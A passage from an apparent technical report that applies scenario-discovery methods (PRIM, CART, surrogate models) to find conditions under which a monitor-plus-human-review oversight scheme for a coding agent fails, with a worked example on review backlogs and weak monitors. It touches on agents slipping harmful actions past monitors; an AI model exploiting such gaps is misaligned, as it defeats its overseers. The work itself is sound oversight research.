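After running and labelling the cases, the analyst needs a way to compare candidate failure regions. Two of the standard measures have exact formulas:

coverage = failures inside the region / all failures

density = failures inside the region / all cases inside the region

In machine learning, coverage is called recall and density is called precision. Either is easy to maximise alone. A region containing every case has 100 percent coverage, and a region drawn tightly around a single failure has 100 percent density, but neither region is useful to a company. Making a region larger usually raises coverage and lowers density.

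The two measures are related:

density = coverage × (share of all cases that fail) / (share of all cases inside the region)

A density is therefore hard to interpret without the overall failure rate. A density of 72 percent is impressive if 10 percent of all cases fail, but it would have been a poor result for the California water plan, where 60 percent of all cases failed.

Interpretability, meaning how easily people can understand and use the description of a region, has no agreed formula. Bryant treats it as decreasing with the number of regions and the number of conditions they restrict. Ter Horst and colleagues list several proxies, including decision-tree depth, and cite the scenario planner Peter Schwartz's rule of thumb of no more than three or four regions, each using two or three conditions. For an oversight scheme, it also matters whether the company can measure those conditions,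 so "review capacity below 3 percent" is more useful than an equally short rule about an agent's hidden abilities.

### How PRIM finds a region

PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box that contains every case and trims it a little at a time:

1. For each condition, identify two thin slices of the box: the cases with the lowest values and the cases with the highest values.
2. Work out the share of failures that would remain after removing each slice.
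3. Remove the slice that leaves the highest share. This is called peeling.
4. Repeat until the box reaches a minimum size.
5. Try adding slices back at the edges, and keep any that do not lower the density. This is called pasting.

The peeling fraction is the share of the cases still in the box that each slice removes, usually 5 or 10 percent. When a condition is a category, such as the choice between rival models of debate, a slice has to remove more than that, so Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen's rule adjusts for the amount of data removed.

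A test function that Arzamasov and Böhm use makes the procedure easy to follow. It has five conditions, each between 0 and 1. A case fails if condition 1 is above 0.6 and condition 2 is above 0.8, and the other three conditions make no difference. Failures therefore fill 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percent, of the space. (The original also mislabels 0.2 percent of cases at random, which this calculation ignores.) With a peeling fraction of 5 percent and plenty of data, the first peel has these options:

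| Slice removed | Share of failures lost | Density of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest values of condition 1 | 0% | 8.42% |
| Lowest values of condition 2 | 0% | 8.42% |
| Either end of condition 3, 4 or 5 | 5% | 8.00% |
| Highest values of condition 1 | 12.5% | 7.37% |
| Highest values of condition 2 | 25% | 6.32% |

At each step, PRIM removes low values of condition 1 or condition 2, which tie as the best choice. After about 50 peels, the box has shrunk to the 8 percent of the space where every case fails. With a peeling fraction of 10 percent, this would take about 24 peels.

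The method is "patient" because it takes small steps. Removing a 5 percent slice leaves most of the options open, whereas removing half the data would commit the search to one direction. But thin slices need a lot of data. With 400 cases, a 5 percent slice contains 20. A slice from a condition that makes no difference should contain 1.6 failures on average, but about 19 percent of the time it will contain none and look just as good to remove as a slice from condition 1 or 2. There are six such slices, so the chance that at least one contains no failures is about 70 percent. With 1,600 cases, each slice contains 80, and that chance falls below 1 percent.

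Arzamasov and Böhm show this effect by drawing only 100 cases from the same function, nine of which were failures. PRIM restricted conditions 3 and 4, which don't matter, and then had to stop because only 20 cases were left in the box, at least 11 of them successes. Arzamasov (2020) calls PRIM's results on small datasets essentially random in a later dissertation, *Comprehensible and Robust Knowledge Discovery from Small Datasets*.

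Pasting appears to matter much less than peeling. Arzamasov and Böhm ran PRIM with and without pasting on 33 test models, and the average quality of the results hardly changed.

### Choosing a box and looking for another

PRIM produces a series of boxes, one after each peel. The analyst plots their coverage against their density to get a trade-off curve, which begins with the box that contains all the sampled cases. As the peeling continues, density generally rises and coverage falls. A company that wants a warning sign might choose a box with high coverage, so that few failures happen outside it. If staying out of the box means shutting down a profitable product, the company might prefer high density, so that it rarely shuts the product down when oversight would have worked.

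The curve may not contain the best possible boxes. Kwakkel points out in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* that PRIM uses only density to choose each peel, and that the analyst considers coverage and interpretability afterwards, when choosing a box. The search can also get stuck at a box that no single peel improves, even though a very different box would be better.

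One box rarely contains all the failures. To look for another, the analyst sets the first box aside and runs PRIM again. By default, the software package EMA Workbench deletes every case inside the first box, but it can instead keep those cases and relabel them all as uninteresting. A new box can overlap the old one without lowering its density if the cases were deleted, whereas any overlap with relabelled cases lowers the density and so pushes the search towards a separate region.

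### PRIM on the biofuel data

The standard example of the method is Bryant and Lempert's 2010 study of a policy requiring the United States to get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. A case counted as a failure if the economic cost was unacceptably high. They varied nine conditions by Latin hypercube sampling, and 89 of the 882 cases failed, or about 10 percent.

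The tutorial for EMA Workbench runs PRIM on these data with a peeling fraction of 10 percent. These are some of the boxes it finds:

| Conditions restricted | Cases in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
| 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |
| 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |

If PRIM chose by density alone, it would return the last box, in which every case is a failure. But that box needs six restrictions and misses half of the failures. The tutorial follows Bryant and Lempert in choosing the box with four restrictions, then drops one of them, a minimum production cost for biofuel, because a significance test gives it little support. Dropping it costs about 5 percentage points of density and leaves a simpler rule. The policy becomes too expensive when all three of these conditions hold:

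- The low-cost supply of biomass is below 756 million tons, in a range from 450 to 1,000 million.
- The backstop price of biomass is above $150 per ton, in a range from $90 to $200.
- The demand elasticity of transport fuel is between −0.42 and −0.20, in a range from −0.80 to −0.20. An elasticity of −0.4 means that a 10 percent rise in price reduces demand by 4 percent.

The policy fails when cheap biomass is scarce, the alternative is expensive, and drivers keep buying nearly as much fuel when prices rise. The other six conditions, including the cost of making biofuel and the supply of oil, do not appear in the rule, so a policymaker can give them less attention.

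PRIM finds no acceptable second region. The 787 cases outside the first box contain 21 failures, nearly a quarter of all failures, and the best box among these cases has a density of 35 percent, below the 80 percent the tutorial requires. (The tutorial's text calls this figure coverage, but it is density.) A company with a similar result for its oversight scheme couldn't assume the scheme was safe just because conditions had stayed outside the first box.

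### How CART differs

CART, short for classification and regression trees, divides all the cases in two at a single value of one condition. It then divides each part again, and so on, until the parts reach a minimum size or further splits no longer help. At each step, it chooses the split that leaves the parts as pure as possible. The usual measure is Gini impurity, which for two outcomes is

impurity = 1 − f² − (1 − f)²

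where f is the share of failures. Impurity is 0 when a part contains only failures or only successes, and 0.5 when it is half and half.

In the biofuel data, the impurity before any split is 0.181. Splitting at a demand elasticity of −0.32 puts 64 failures among 173 cases on one side and 25 failures among 709 cases on the other. The average impurity, weighted by the number of cases in each part, falls to 0.146. CART continues until it has eight boxes:

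| Demand elasticity | Backstop price | Other restriction | Cases | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.32 to −0.20 | Above $148 | None | 84 | 54 |
| −0.44 to −0.32 | Above $171 | None | 46 | 20 |
| −0.32 to −0.20 | Below $148 | Biofuel yield below 89 gallons per ton | 44 | 10 |
| −0.44 to −0.32 | $144 to $171 | None | 44 | 4 |
| −0.80 to −0.44 | Any | Biofuel yield below 82 gallons per ton | 46 | 1 |
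| Three remaining boxes | | | 618 | 0 |

CART's best single box has 61 percent coverage and 64 percent density, both lower than those of PRIM's box with three restrictions. Adding the next-best box raises coverage to 83 percent but lowers density to 57 percent. CART never splits on the supply of cheap biomass, which was important in the PRIM results.

On the other hand, CART shows where the policy works. Its three boxes without failures contain 70 percent of all cases. This is useful because a company deciding whether to deploy an agent wants to know where the oversight scheme works as well as where it fails. CART can also handle more than two outcomes at once, so it could separate cases where the scheme missed harm from cases where false alarms stopped the work. With PRIM, the analyst would normally have to run a separate search for each outcome.

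CART needs fewer decisions from the analyst than PRIM, but it returns one set of boxes instead of a trade-off curve to choose from. That set is often too large to explain, and the boxes can change a lot when the analyst draws a new sample. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen note that PRIM can restrict too many conditions or put two separate regions into one box. They find neither method clearly superior and suggest running both, which is easy to do in EMA Workbench. Any disagreement between the two methods, such as the one over biomass supply, shows the analyst where to look more closely.

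### Slanted and curved boundaries

Both methods draw boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes, but the real boundary between success and failure may not be parallel to them. In the biofuel data, CART's boxes look like steps along a slanted line. When drivers respond very little to prices, most cases fail once the backstop price passes $148, but when they respond somewhat more, failures become common only above $171.

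The failure regions of oversight schemes are likely to have slanted boundaries too. Suppose that review capacity and the volume of flags each vary uniformly from 0 to 10 percent of all actions, and that a scheme fails whenever there are more flags than reviewers can read. On a graph of the two conditions, the failures fill the triangle on one side of the diagonal. A box with capacity below 5 percent and flags above 5 percent contains only failures, but its coverage is just 50 percent. Widening the box to capacity below 7 percent and flags above 3 percent raises coverage to 82 percent but lowers density to 84 percent, and no box can reach 100 percent on both.

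Curved boundaries cause the same problem. For example, the boundary is curved if a scheme fails whenever the detection rate multiplied by reviewer accuracy is below 50 percent. Reviewers then need to recognise at least 83 percent of what the monitor flags if its detection rate is 60 percent, but only 56 percent if its detection rate is 90 percent.

Several researchers have tried to avoid this problem by letting the boundaries tilt. One approach rotates all the data before running PRIM. Another uses oblique trees, which work like CART but split on a weighted sum of several conditions. Ter Horst and colleagues tested an oblique tree called HHCART(D), chosen from six candidates, on two flat shapes whose boundaries they already knew: a rectangle rotated 45 degrees, and a barbell with two round ends joined by a bar. Each had 10,000 cases and a slightly blurred edge.

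| Shape | Method | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Rectangle | Oblique tree | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | Oblique tree | 1 | 88% | 79% |

They concluded that the oblique tree did not outperform PRIM or CART. It should have had a clear advantage on the rectangle, since four slanted lines describe the shape perfectly, but it didn't find them. Like CART, it picks the best split at each step without planning ahead, and it considers only a few directions for each split. It captured the whole barbell in one region, but describing that region took four inequalities, each combining both conditions.

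The conclusion depends partly on how much a reader values simplicity. On the rectangle, the oblique tree had slightly better coverage and density than PRIM, but ter Horst and colleagues ranked it lower because its rules were harder to understand. They tested only one oblique method on two shapes with two conditions each, so a better-designed tree might still succeed, but PRIM is a reasonable default for now.

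A simpler remedy often works for oversight schemes. If the analyst suspects that the balance between flags and reviewers matters, they can divide flags by review capacity for every case and add that ratio to the data as another condition. In the triangle example, the rule "the ratio is above 1" has a coverage and density of 100 percent. It is also easier to explain than a weighted sum, because it means that reviewers can't keep up. The analyst has to think of the ratio first, though they can often find it in the model's formulas.

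### Surrogate models

A surrogate model deals with the shortage of data that makes PRIM unreliable. Arzamasov and Böhm add one step between the runs and the search:

1. Run the real simulation a few hundred times.
2. Train a random forest on the results. This is a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees.
3. Draw 100,000 new combinations of conditions and use the forest to predict the result of each.
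4. Run PRIM on the predictions.

The forest adds no information beyond the original runs, but it uses more of them to assess each slice. When PRIM assesses a thin slice, it uses only the cases inside that slice, which might number 20. The forest is fitted to all the runs, so its estimate for the slice also draws on patterns in the rest of the data. The forest makes some errors, but in most of the tests they did less damage than the chance variation in such small samples.

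The tests covered 32 mathematical functions and a simulation of an electricity grid, and Arzamasov and Böhm repeated each one 50 times. These are averages over all 33 models, using the version of the method in which the forest predicts a plain success or failure:

| Measure | PRIM, 400 runs | PRIM with surrogate, 400 runs | PRIM, 1,600 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the last box | 81% | 91% | 91% |
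| Area under the trade-off curve | 41 | 49 | 49 |
| Overlap between boxes from different samples | 43% | 53% | 47% |
| Conditions restricted | 7.7 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

With the surrogate, 400 runs gave results about as good as 1,600 runs without it. The boxes were also simpler. In the 19 models where some conditions had no effect, ordinary PRIM restricted an average of 2.8 too many conditions at 400 runs, while the surrogate version restricted 0.1 too many.

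Live tests of AI systems might be feasible only with a reduction this large. At two hours of engineers' time per case, 1,600 cases take 3,200 hours and 400 cases take 800. The company could use some of the freed hours to repeat cases near the edge of the failure region. However, nobody appears to have published a use of the method on live AI tests, and the 75 percent is an average over 33 simulation models from other fields, some of which showed a smaller reduction.

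Live AI tests may also be harder to imitate than the test functions. A random forest can predict a failure region only if some of the original runs landed in it, and it can easily smooth away a narrow region. If an agent evades the monitor through a weakness that none of the 400 tests involved, the 100,000 predictions won't include it either. The surrogate reduces the number of runs needed to describe a region, but a 95 percent chance of hitting a region that fills 1 percent of the space still takes 299 random runs.

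The analyst should also calculate the final coverage and density from real tests that the forest never saw. Otherwise, the figures describe the forest's predictions and may not reflect how the scheme performs. With 400 live tests, the analyst could train the forest on 300 and keep 100 for this check. If a tenth of those 100 are failures, the coverage figure is based on only ten cases, so a company with rare failures may need to set aside more tests.

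## A worked example with a monitor and limited human review

The example below models the coding agent, its monitor and the engineers who review the monitor's flags. It is small enough that a reader can follow the whole search by hand. All its values are illustrative, so its failure regions are not evidence about any real scheme.

### Four conditions at four levels

| Condition | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
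|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's lead over the agent, in Elo points | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 |
| Detection rate at that lead | 0.760 | 0.909 | 0.969 | 0.990 |
| Reviewer accuracy | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| False-flag rate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Review capacity, as a share of all actions | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |

The second row follows from the first by the Elo formula, so the five rows give four independent conditions. With so few conditions, it is practical to run a full grid of every combination, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 cases. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen reanalysed a study of the world economy that sorted a large model's inputs into four groups of related assumptions and ran a full grid of 286 cases.

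The model is the queue formula from the section on monitors:

share of harmful actions caught = detection rate × reviewer accuracy × min(1, review capacity / false-flag rate)

Harmful actions are so rare in this example that they add almost nothing to the number of flags, so we use the false-flag rate as a proxy for that number. A case fails if the scheme catches less than 70 percent of harmful actions, a looser threshold than the 90 percent in the earlier claim about the coding agent.

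Every level gives the monitor a lead. The monitor is usually the weaker system overall, but a weaker system can still be better at a particular task. In the backdoor game in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50 percent success rate against the weakest overseers. Stronger attackers won more often only because more of their backdoors worked, and those that worked were no harder to spot than weaker attackers' working backdoors.

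The monitor's values are fairly close to some published measurements. Anthropic's classifier caught 83 percent of dangerous actions in real sessions, which corresponds to a lead of about 275 points. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent, which corresponds to a rise in the lead from about 350 to 450 points.

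The values assumed for the reviewers are much more optimistic. If reviewers were as poor as the paid testers in Anthropic's study, all 256 cases would fail, because even with the best monitor and no backlog, no case passes unless reviewer accuracy is at least 0.71. The example therefore suits a company whose engineers examine flagged actions carefully. With inattentive reviewers, the scheme would fail in every case, so identifying a failure region would not help.

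### Counting the failures

Three cases show how the formula works:

| Lead | Accuracy | False-flag rate | Capacity | Share caught | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.95 | 1% | 4% | 0.909 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.864 | Pass |
| 400 | 0.95 | 4% | 2% | 0.909 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.432 | Fail |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.5% | 8% | 0.760 × 0.90 × 1 = 0.684 | Fail |

The first two cases have the same monitor and the same engineers reviewing its flags. In the second case, the monitor raises twice as many flags as the engineers can read, so half of the harmful actions it flags go unreviewed. In the third case, the engineers could read 16 times as many flags as they receive, but the monitor and the engineers together miss too many harmful actions.

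Nobody has to calculate all 256 cases separately. If the engineers can read every flag, the share caught is just the detection rate multiplied by reviewer accuracy:

| Monitor's lead | Accuracy 0.80 | Accuracy 0.90 | Accuracy 0.95 | Accuracy 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | **0.608** | **0.684** | 0.722 | 0.752 |
| 400 | 0.727 | 0.818 | 0.864 | 0.900 |
| 600 | 0.775 | 0.872 | 0.921 | 0.960 |
| 800 | 0.792 | 0.891 | 0.941 | 0.980 |

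Only the two values in bold are below 0.7, so 2 of the 16 combinations of lead and accuracy fail whenever the false-flag rate and capacity let the engineers keep up.

If there are more flags than the engineers can read, all 16 combinations fail. On this grid, whenever false flags exceed capacity, they are at least double it, so the engineers read at most half of the flags. Even the best monitor and reviewers then catch at most 0.980 × 0.5 = 0.490 of harmful actions.

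The next table gives the number of failures among the 16 cases at each false-flag rate and capacity:

| False-flag rate | Capacity 1% | Capacity 2% | Capacity 4% | Capacity 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2% | 16 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4% | 16 | 16 | 2 | 2 |

False flags exceed capacity in three cells, which contain 3 × 16 = 48 failures. The other 13 cells contain 13 × 2 = 26. In total, 74 of the 256 cases fail, or 28.9 percent.

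The scheme can therefore fail in two separate ways, through an overloaded queue or through a weak pairing of monitor and reviewers. An analyst with a larger model would not know this in advance, so the next step is to search for the failures with PRIM, without using the tables.

### Peeling the grid

PRIM starts with all 256 cases and considers removing the highest or lowest level of each condition. Each of these slices contains 64 cases:

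| Slice removed | Failures lost | Density of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| False-flag rate 0.5% | 8 | 34.4% |
| Capacity 8% | 8 | 34.4% |
| Lead 800 | 12 | 32.3% |
| Accuracy 0.99 | 12 | 32.3% |
| Accuracy 0.80 | 25 | 25.5% |
| False-flag rate 4% | 36 | 19.8% |
| Capacity 1% | 36 | 19.8% |
| Lead 200 | 38 | 18.8% |

These slices are much larger than the usual 5 or 10 percent of the data, because the smallest possible cut to a condition with four levels removes one whole level. PRIM is therefore less patient here than it would be with finely spaced values.

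The two best slices tie. Removing the 0.5 percent false-flag rate and continuing from there gives this series of boxes:

| Peel | Level removed | Cases left | Failures left | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 256 | 74 | 28.9% | 100% |
| 1 | False-flag rate 0.5% | 192 | 66 | 34.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | False-flag rate 1% | 128 | 58 | 45.3% | 78.4% |
| 3 | Capacity 8% | 96 | 54 | 56.3% | 73.0% |
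| 4 | Capacity 4% | 64 | 50 | 78.1% | 67.6% |
| 5 | False-flag rate 2% | 32 | 32 | 100% | 43.2% |

The search stops after the fifth peel because every remaining case is a failure.

Ties occur at the first, third and fifth peels. At the first, the analyst could remove the 8 percent capacity level instead. PRIM would then remove the other levels in a different order but would reach the same box after four peels, with the same density and coverage at every step.

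The tie at the third peel is more important. Removing either the 8 percent capacity or the 2 percent false-flag rate would raise density to 56.3 percent, but the first removes 32 cases and the second removes 64. By default, EMA Workbench's *prim*, the module that runs the algorithm, divides the gain in density by the amount of data removed, so it removes the smaller slice. A rule based only on density could choose either slice. If it removed the larger one, coverage would fall straight to 48.6 percent, and the 64-case box from the fourth peel would never appear on the trade-off curve.

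At the fifth peel, an analyst could remove either the 2 percent false-flag rate or the 2 percent capacity. Removing the false-flag rate leaves "false flags at 4 percent, capacity at most 2 percent", while removing the capacity leaves "false flags at least 2 percent, capacity at 1 percent". Both boxes contain 32 cases, all failures, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Reporting only one would give the company a misleadingly precise rule.

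Two programs can therefore return different boxes from identical data. According to EMA Workbench, the handling of ties is one reason its results for the biofuel data differ slightly from those in the original article, though the overall conclusions are the same. Ties are more common on a coarse grid than in a sample of continuous values, so an analyst using a grid should check each tie before choosing a box.

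### Choosing the first region

The box after the fourth peel is the best choice for most purposes. Its rule is "false flags at least 2 percent and capacity at most 2 percent", and 50 of its 64 cases fail. A fifth peel would remove the 14 passing cases, but also 18 of the 50 failures.

In all 14 passing cases, the false-flag rate and the capacity are both exactly 2 percent, so the engineers can read every flag but have no time to spare. A company that wants an early warning would probably be glad that the region includes these cases.

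The box also contains two failures caused by a monitor lead of only 200 points and reviewer accuracy of 0.90 or lower, not by the queue. They too have 2 percent false flags and 2 percent capacity, and PRIM counts them towards the box's density even though hiring more reviewers would not prevent them.

### Finding the second region

The first region leaves 24 of the 74 failures unexplained. To find them, the analyst deletes the 64 cases in the first region and runs PRIM on the other 192. The density starts at only 12.5 percent:

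| Level removed | Cases left | Failures left | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 192 | 24 | 12.5% |
| Lead 800 | 144 | 24 | 16.7% |
| Lead 600 | 96 | 24 | 25.0% |
| Lead 400 | 48 | 24 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy 0.99 | 36 | 24 | 66.7% |
| Accuracy 0.95 | 24 | 24 | 100% |

None of the peels removes a failure. The second region is "lead of 200 and accuracy at most 0.90", and it contains all of the remaining failures and no other cases.

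Leads of 400 points or more don't appear in this rule because extra Elo points soon stop making much difference. Raising the lead from 200 to 400 adds 15 percentage points to the detection rate, whereas raising it from 600 to 800 adds only 2.

Together, the two regions contain 64 + 24 = 88 cases, of which 74 are failures. Their joint coverage is 100 percent and their joint density is 84.1 percent. The other 14 cases are the ones in which the engineers can only just keep up.

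EMA Workbench's other setting keeps the cases from the first region but relabels them as uninteresting, which makes the second region look different. The rule "lead of 200 and accuracy at most 0.90" covers 32 cases in the full grid, all of which fail. But 8 of them also belong to the first region, so relabelling lowers the rule's density to 75 percent. Further peeling could raise it to 100 percent by adding a restriction such as "false flags at most 1 percent". A manager might then wrongly conclude that a weak monitor is a problem only when false alarms are rare.

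### Replacing two conditions with their ratio

PRIM's first region includes 14 passing cases because the region has to be a box. In the table of failures by false-flag rate and capacity, the three cells with 16 failures form a small triangle, and the smallest box around them also includes the cell where both values are 2 percent.

Dividing the false-flag rate by capacity, as the previous section suggested, avoids this because the two affect the result only through their ratio. A false-flag rate of 4 percent with a capacity of 2 percent has the same effect as a rate of 2 percent with a capacity of 1 percent. This reduces the 16 pairs of values to seven ratios, from 1/16 to 4.

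If the analyst replaces the two conditions with false flags divided by capacity, PRIM takes these steps:

| Ratio removed | Cases left | Failures left | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 74 | 28.9% | 100% |
| 1/16 | 240 | 72 | 30.0% | 97.3% |
| 1/8 | 208 | 68 | 32.7% | 91.9% |
| 1/4 | 160 | 62 | 38.8% | 83.8% |
| 1/2 | 96 | 54 | 56.3% | 73.0% |
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 100% | 64.9% |

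The resulting box is "ratio above 1". All 48 cases in it are failures, and they make up 64.9 percent of all failures. In the first search, the box with 100 percent density covered only 43.2 percent.

A second search finds "lead of 200 and accuracy at most 0.90" again, this time with 26 failures in the 26 cases left under that rule. The two rules together describe all 74 failures and include no passing cases:

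| Description | Cases | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False flags at least 2%, capacity at most 2% | 64 | 50 | 67.6% | 78.1% |
| The same, plus lead of 200 and accuracy at most 0.90 | 88 | 74 | 100% | 84.1% |
| Ratio above 1 | 48 | 48 | 64.9% | 100% |
| The same, plus lead of 200 and accuracy at most 0.90 | 74 | 74 | 100% | 100% |

This run uses EMA Workbench's default rule. A rule based on density alone finds the same two regions in the opposite order, starting with the weak monitor.

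The ratio also makes CART's results much simpler. With the original four conditions, CART needs 11 boxes to sort all 256 cases correctly, and the smallest contains only two cases. With the ratio, it needs four boxes. It first separates the cases with a ratio above 1, then those with a lead of 200, and finally those with an accuracy of 0.90 or lower.

An analyst who is unsure about the ratio can add it to the data alongside the two original conditions. PRIM then makes the same first four peels, but at the fifth it removes the cases with a ratio of 1. It ends with the right 48 cases and three restrictions: false flags at least 2 percent, capacity at most 2 percent, and ratio above 1. On this grid, the third restriction implies the other two, so the analyst can delete them without changing which cases the rule covers.

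### Deciding which conditions to combine

The example suggests looking at the model's formulas before running the search. If two inputs affect the result only through their ratio, product or difference, the analyst should try that combination as a condition. This takes a few minutes, and here it removed every passing case from the failure regions.

An algorithm can look for combinations too, but it may choose ones that nobody can explain. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, ter Horst (2025) applied the oblique tree HHCART(D) to a model of the European Union's energy transition. The tree produced complicated rules that, on inspection, amounted to simple rules about single factors.

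People do accept combined conditions if the combination makes sense to them. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, ran two experiments on how people judge the results of scenario discovery. Participants preferred the more accurate and simpler regions produced by rotating the inputs, but mainly when the combined inputs were conceptually similar. False flags and review capacity are clearly similar, since both are shares of the agent's actions and both describe the engineers' workload. A weighted sum of reviewer accuracy and false-flag rate would instead combine dissimilar inputs, a measure of skill and a measure of volume.

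An analyst who does want to rotate the inputs can use EMA Workbench to limit the rotation to groups of conditions they specify, so that it doesn't mix unrelated ones.

The analyst can also combine too many variables. They could multiply the detection rate, reviewer accuracy and the share of flags that the engineers read, and report that the scheme fails when the product is below 0.7. This rule has perfect coverage and density, but it only repeats the definition of failure. Multiplying just the detection rate and reviewer accuracy is more defensible. It would replace the second region's two restrictions with one and place its boundary exactly. But the company would then have to work out whether the monitor or the reviewers were the problem, because each needs a different remedy.

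Despite its perfect score on the grid, the search can't locate the exact boundary, because no case has a ratio between 1 and 2. The boundary can be calculated from the formula instead. With the best monitor and reviewers, the scheme fails once the ratio exceeds 1.40. With a lead of 200 and an accuracy of 0.95, it fails once the ratio exceeds 1.03. "Ratio above 1" is therefore a conservative rule for failure, since some schemes just above it would work.

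The second region has similar gaps. At a lead of 200 points, the scheme needs a reviewer accuracy of about 0.92, which lies between the tested levels of 0.90 and 0.95. At an accuracy of 0.80, the scheme needs a lead of about 340 points. Without a formula for these values, an analyst would have to run more cases between the tested levels on either side of each boundary.

### Stating the regions in plain language

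A manager deciding on staffing or deployment shouldn't have to learn what an Elo point is. The analyst can translate a lead of 200 into a detection rate of about three-quarters, and an accuracy of 0.90 into one missed action in ten. The regions then become:

- **The first box:** "In most of the cases we tested, oversight failed when the monitor wrongly flagged at least 2 percent of harmless actions and engineers could read no more than 2 percent of all actions."
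- **The ratio:** "Oversight failed in every case where the monitor raised more flags than engineers could read."
- **The weak monitor:** "Even when engineers read every flag, oversight failed if the monitor caught only about three-quarters of harmful actions and engineers missed at least one in ten of those it caught."

The first sentence begins with "in most of the cases we tested" because 78.1 percent is a share of the grid, not a probability.

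The sentence about the ratio is shorter than the one about the first box and needs no percentages. It also still works when the agent's workload changes, because a manager can compare the two daily counts without recalculating review capacity as a share of all actions.

Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts about scenarios from the two traditions. The experts found scenarios written by hand easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought the scenarios from simulation contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing between options. A manager may therefore want a short story with each sentence, such as one about a week in which a software update doubles the false alarms and the engineers fall behind.

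The company could start checking the sentence about the ratio immediately, because its logs should already record how many flags the monitor raises and how many the engineers read. Checking the sentence about the weak monitor would take more work, because the logs don't identify harmful actions that both the monitor and the engineers missed. The company would have to test both with planted harmful actions, as described earlier.

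## Testing whether a failure region can be trusted

PRIM will return a failure region from almost any data, so an analyst has to check whether the region describes the oversight scheme or only the runs. A region can reflect a chance pattern in the sample, the choice of failure threshold, or one assumption in the model. The model can also leave out whatever would make the scheme fail in practice. It makes sense to test for chance first because that takes the least work.

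### Repeating the search on half of the cases

In resampling, the analyst draws a random half of the cases, runs PRIM again and notes which conditions the new box restricts. EMA Workbench repeats this ten times by default. A restriction that arose by chance tends to appear in some reruns but not others.

The table shows the results for the biofuel box with four restrictions. The last column comes from a second test, explained below.

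| Condition | Reruns that restrict it | Quasi-p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demand elasticity | 10 of 10 | Below 0.000001 |
| Biomass backstop price | 10 of 10 | Below 0.000001 |
| Low-cost biomass supply | 10 of 10 | 0.000005 |
| Biofuel production cost | 9 of 10 | 0.157 |
| Biofuel yield | 2 of 10 | Not in the box |
| Electricity co-product | 2 of 10 | Not in the box |
| Three others | 0 of 10 | Not in the box |

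Production cost (labelled "cellulosic cost" in the data) held up nearly as well in the reruns as the first three conditions, but ten reruns are very few, and nine in ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 56 percent. The reruns also all draw on the same 882 cases. If failures happen to be scarce at low production costs in the full sample, they will usually be scarce in a random half of it too. Resampling therefore exposes fragile restrictions, but it can fail to reveal that a pattern running through the whole sample arose by chance.

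### The quasi-p-value test

The second test takes one restriction at a time:

1. Remove the restriction, and count the cases and failures in the larger box that results.
2. Suppose that the restriction is worthless, so that cases in the smaller box fail at the same rate as those in the larger one.
3. Calculate the probability that the smaller box would then contain at least as many failures as it does.

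Without the restriction on production cost, the biofuel box contains 95 cases, of which 68 (71.6 percent) fail. With it, the box contains 87 cases, of which 67 fail. At a failure rate of 71.6 percent, 62 of the 87 would fail on average, and the probability of 67 or more failures would be 0.157, so EMA Workbench's tutorial drops the restriction.

The value is called a quasi-p-value because PRIM chose the restriction by looking at the same data. The restriction removes eight cases, only one of which is a failure. Eight cases drawn at random from the 95 would include one failure or none only about once in 1,900 tries. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because PRIM made about 360 comparisons (18 slices, one at each end of nine conditions, at each of about 20 peels), and the chance that at least one of them would look this unusual by coincidence is roughly one in six.

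The restriction on production cost also looked suspect. Production cost ranges from $67 to $134 per unit, and the restriction starts at about $73, so it excludes only the bottom 8 percent of the range. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) warns that PRIM can cut off the ends of ranges that should stay whole, particularly when it removes very thin slices.

A low quasi-p-value doesn't prove that a restriction matters, either. In the worked example, relabelling the first region's cases could add "false flags at most 1 percent" to the rule about weak monitors, raising the density from 24 failures in 32 cases to 16 in 16. The quasi-p-value would be 0.75¹⁶, or 0.01, so the restriction would pass the test even though it exists only because of the relabelling. Bryant, whose software introduced these tests to scenario discovery, listed the relationship between sampling and significance among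 the questions that still needed theoretical work.

### Scoring the region on new cases

Coverage and density come out too high when the analyst calculates them from the same cases that PRIM searched. The tutorial calculates them this way, so its density of 72 percent for the final biofuel box is probably a little high. The box with 45 failures in 45 cases is more doubtful. A box with a true density of 94 percent would produce that result about 6 percent of the time, even if PRIM had not selected it for its purity.

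The remedy is to score the region on cases the search did not use. If the model is slow, the analyst sets some cases aside before the search. If it is fast, they can run new ones afterwards, as Arzamasov and Böhm did when they scored their boxes on 10,000 separate cases for each test function. A sharp drop in density on the new cases means the region partly reflected chance patterns in the original ones.

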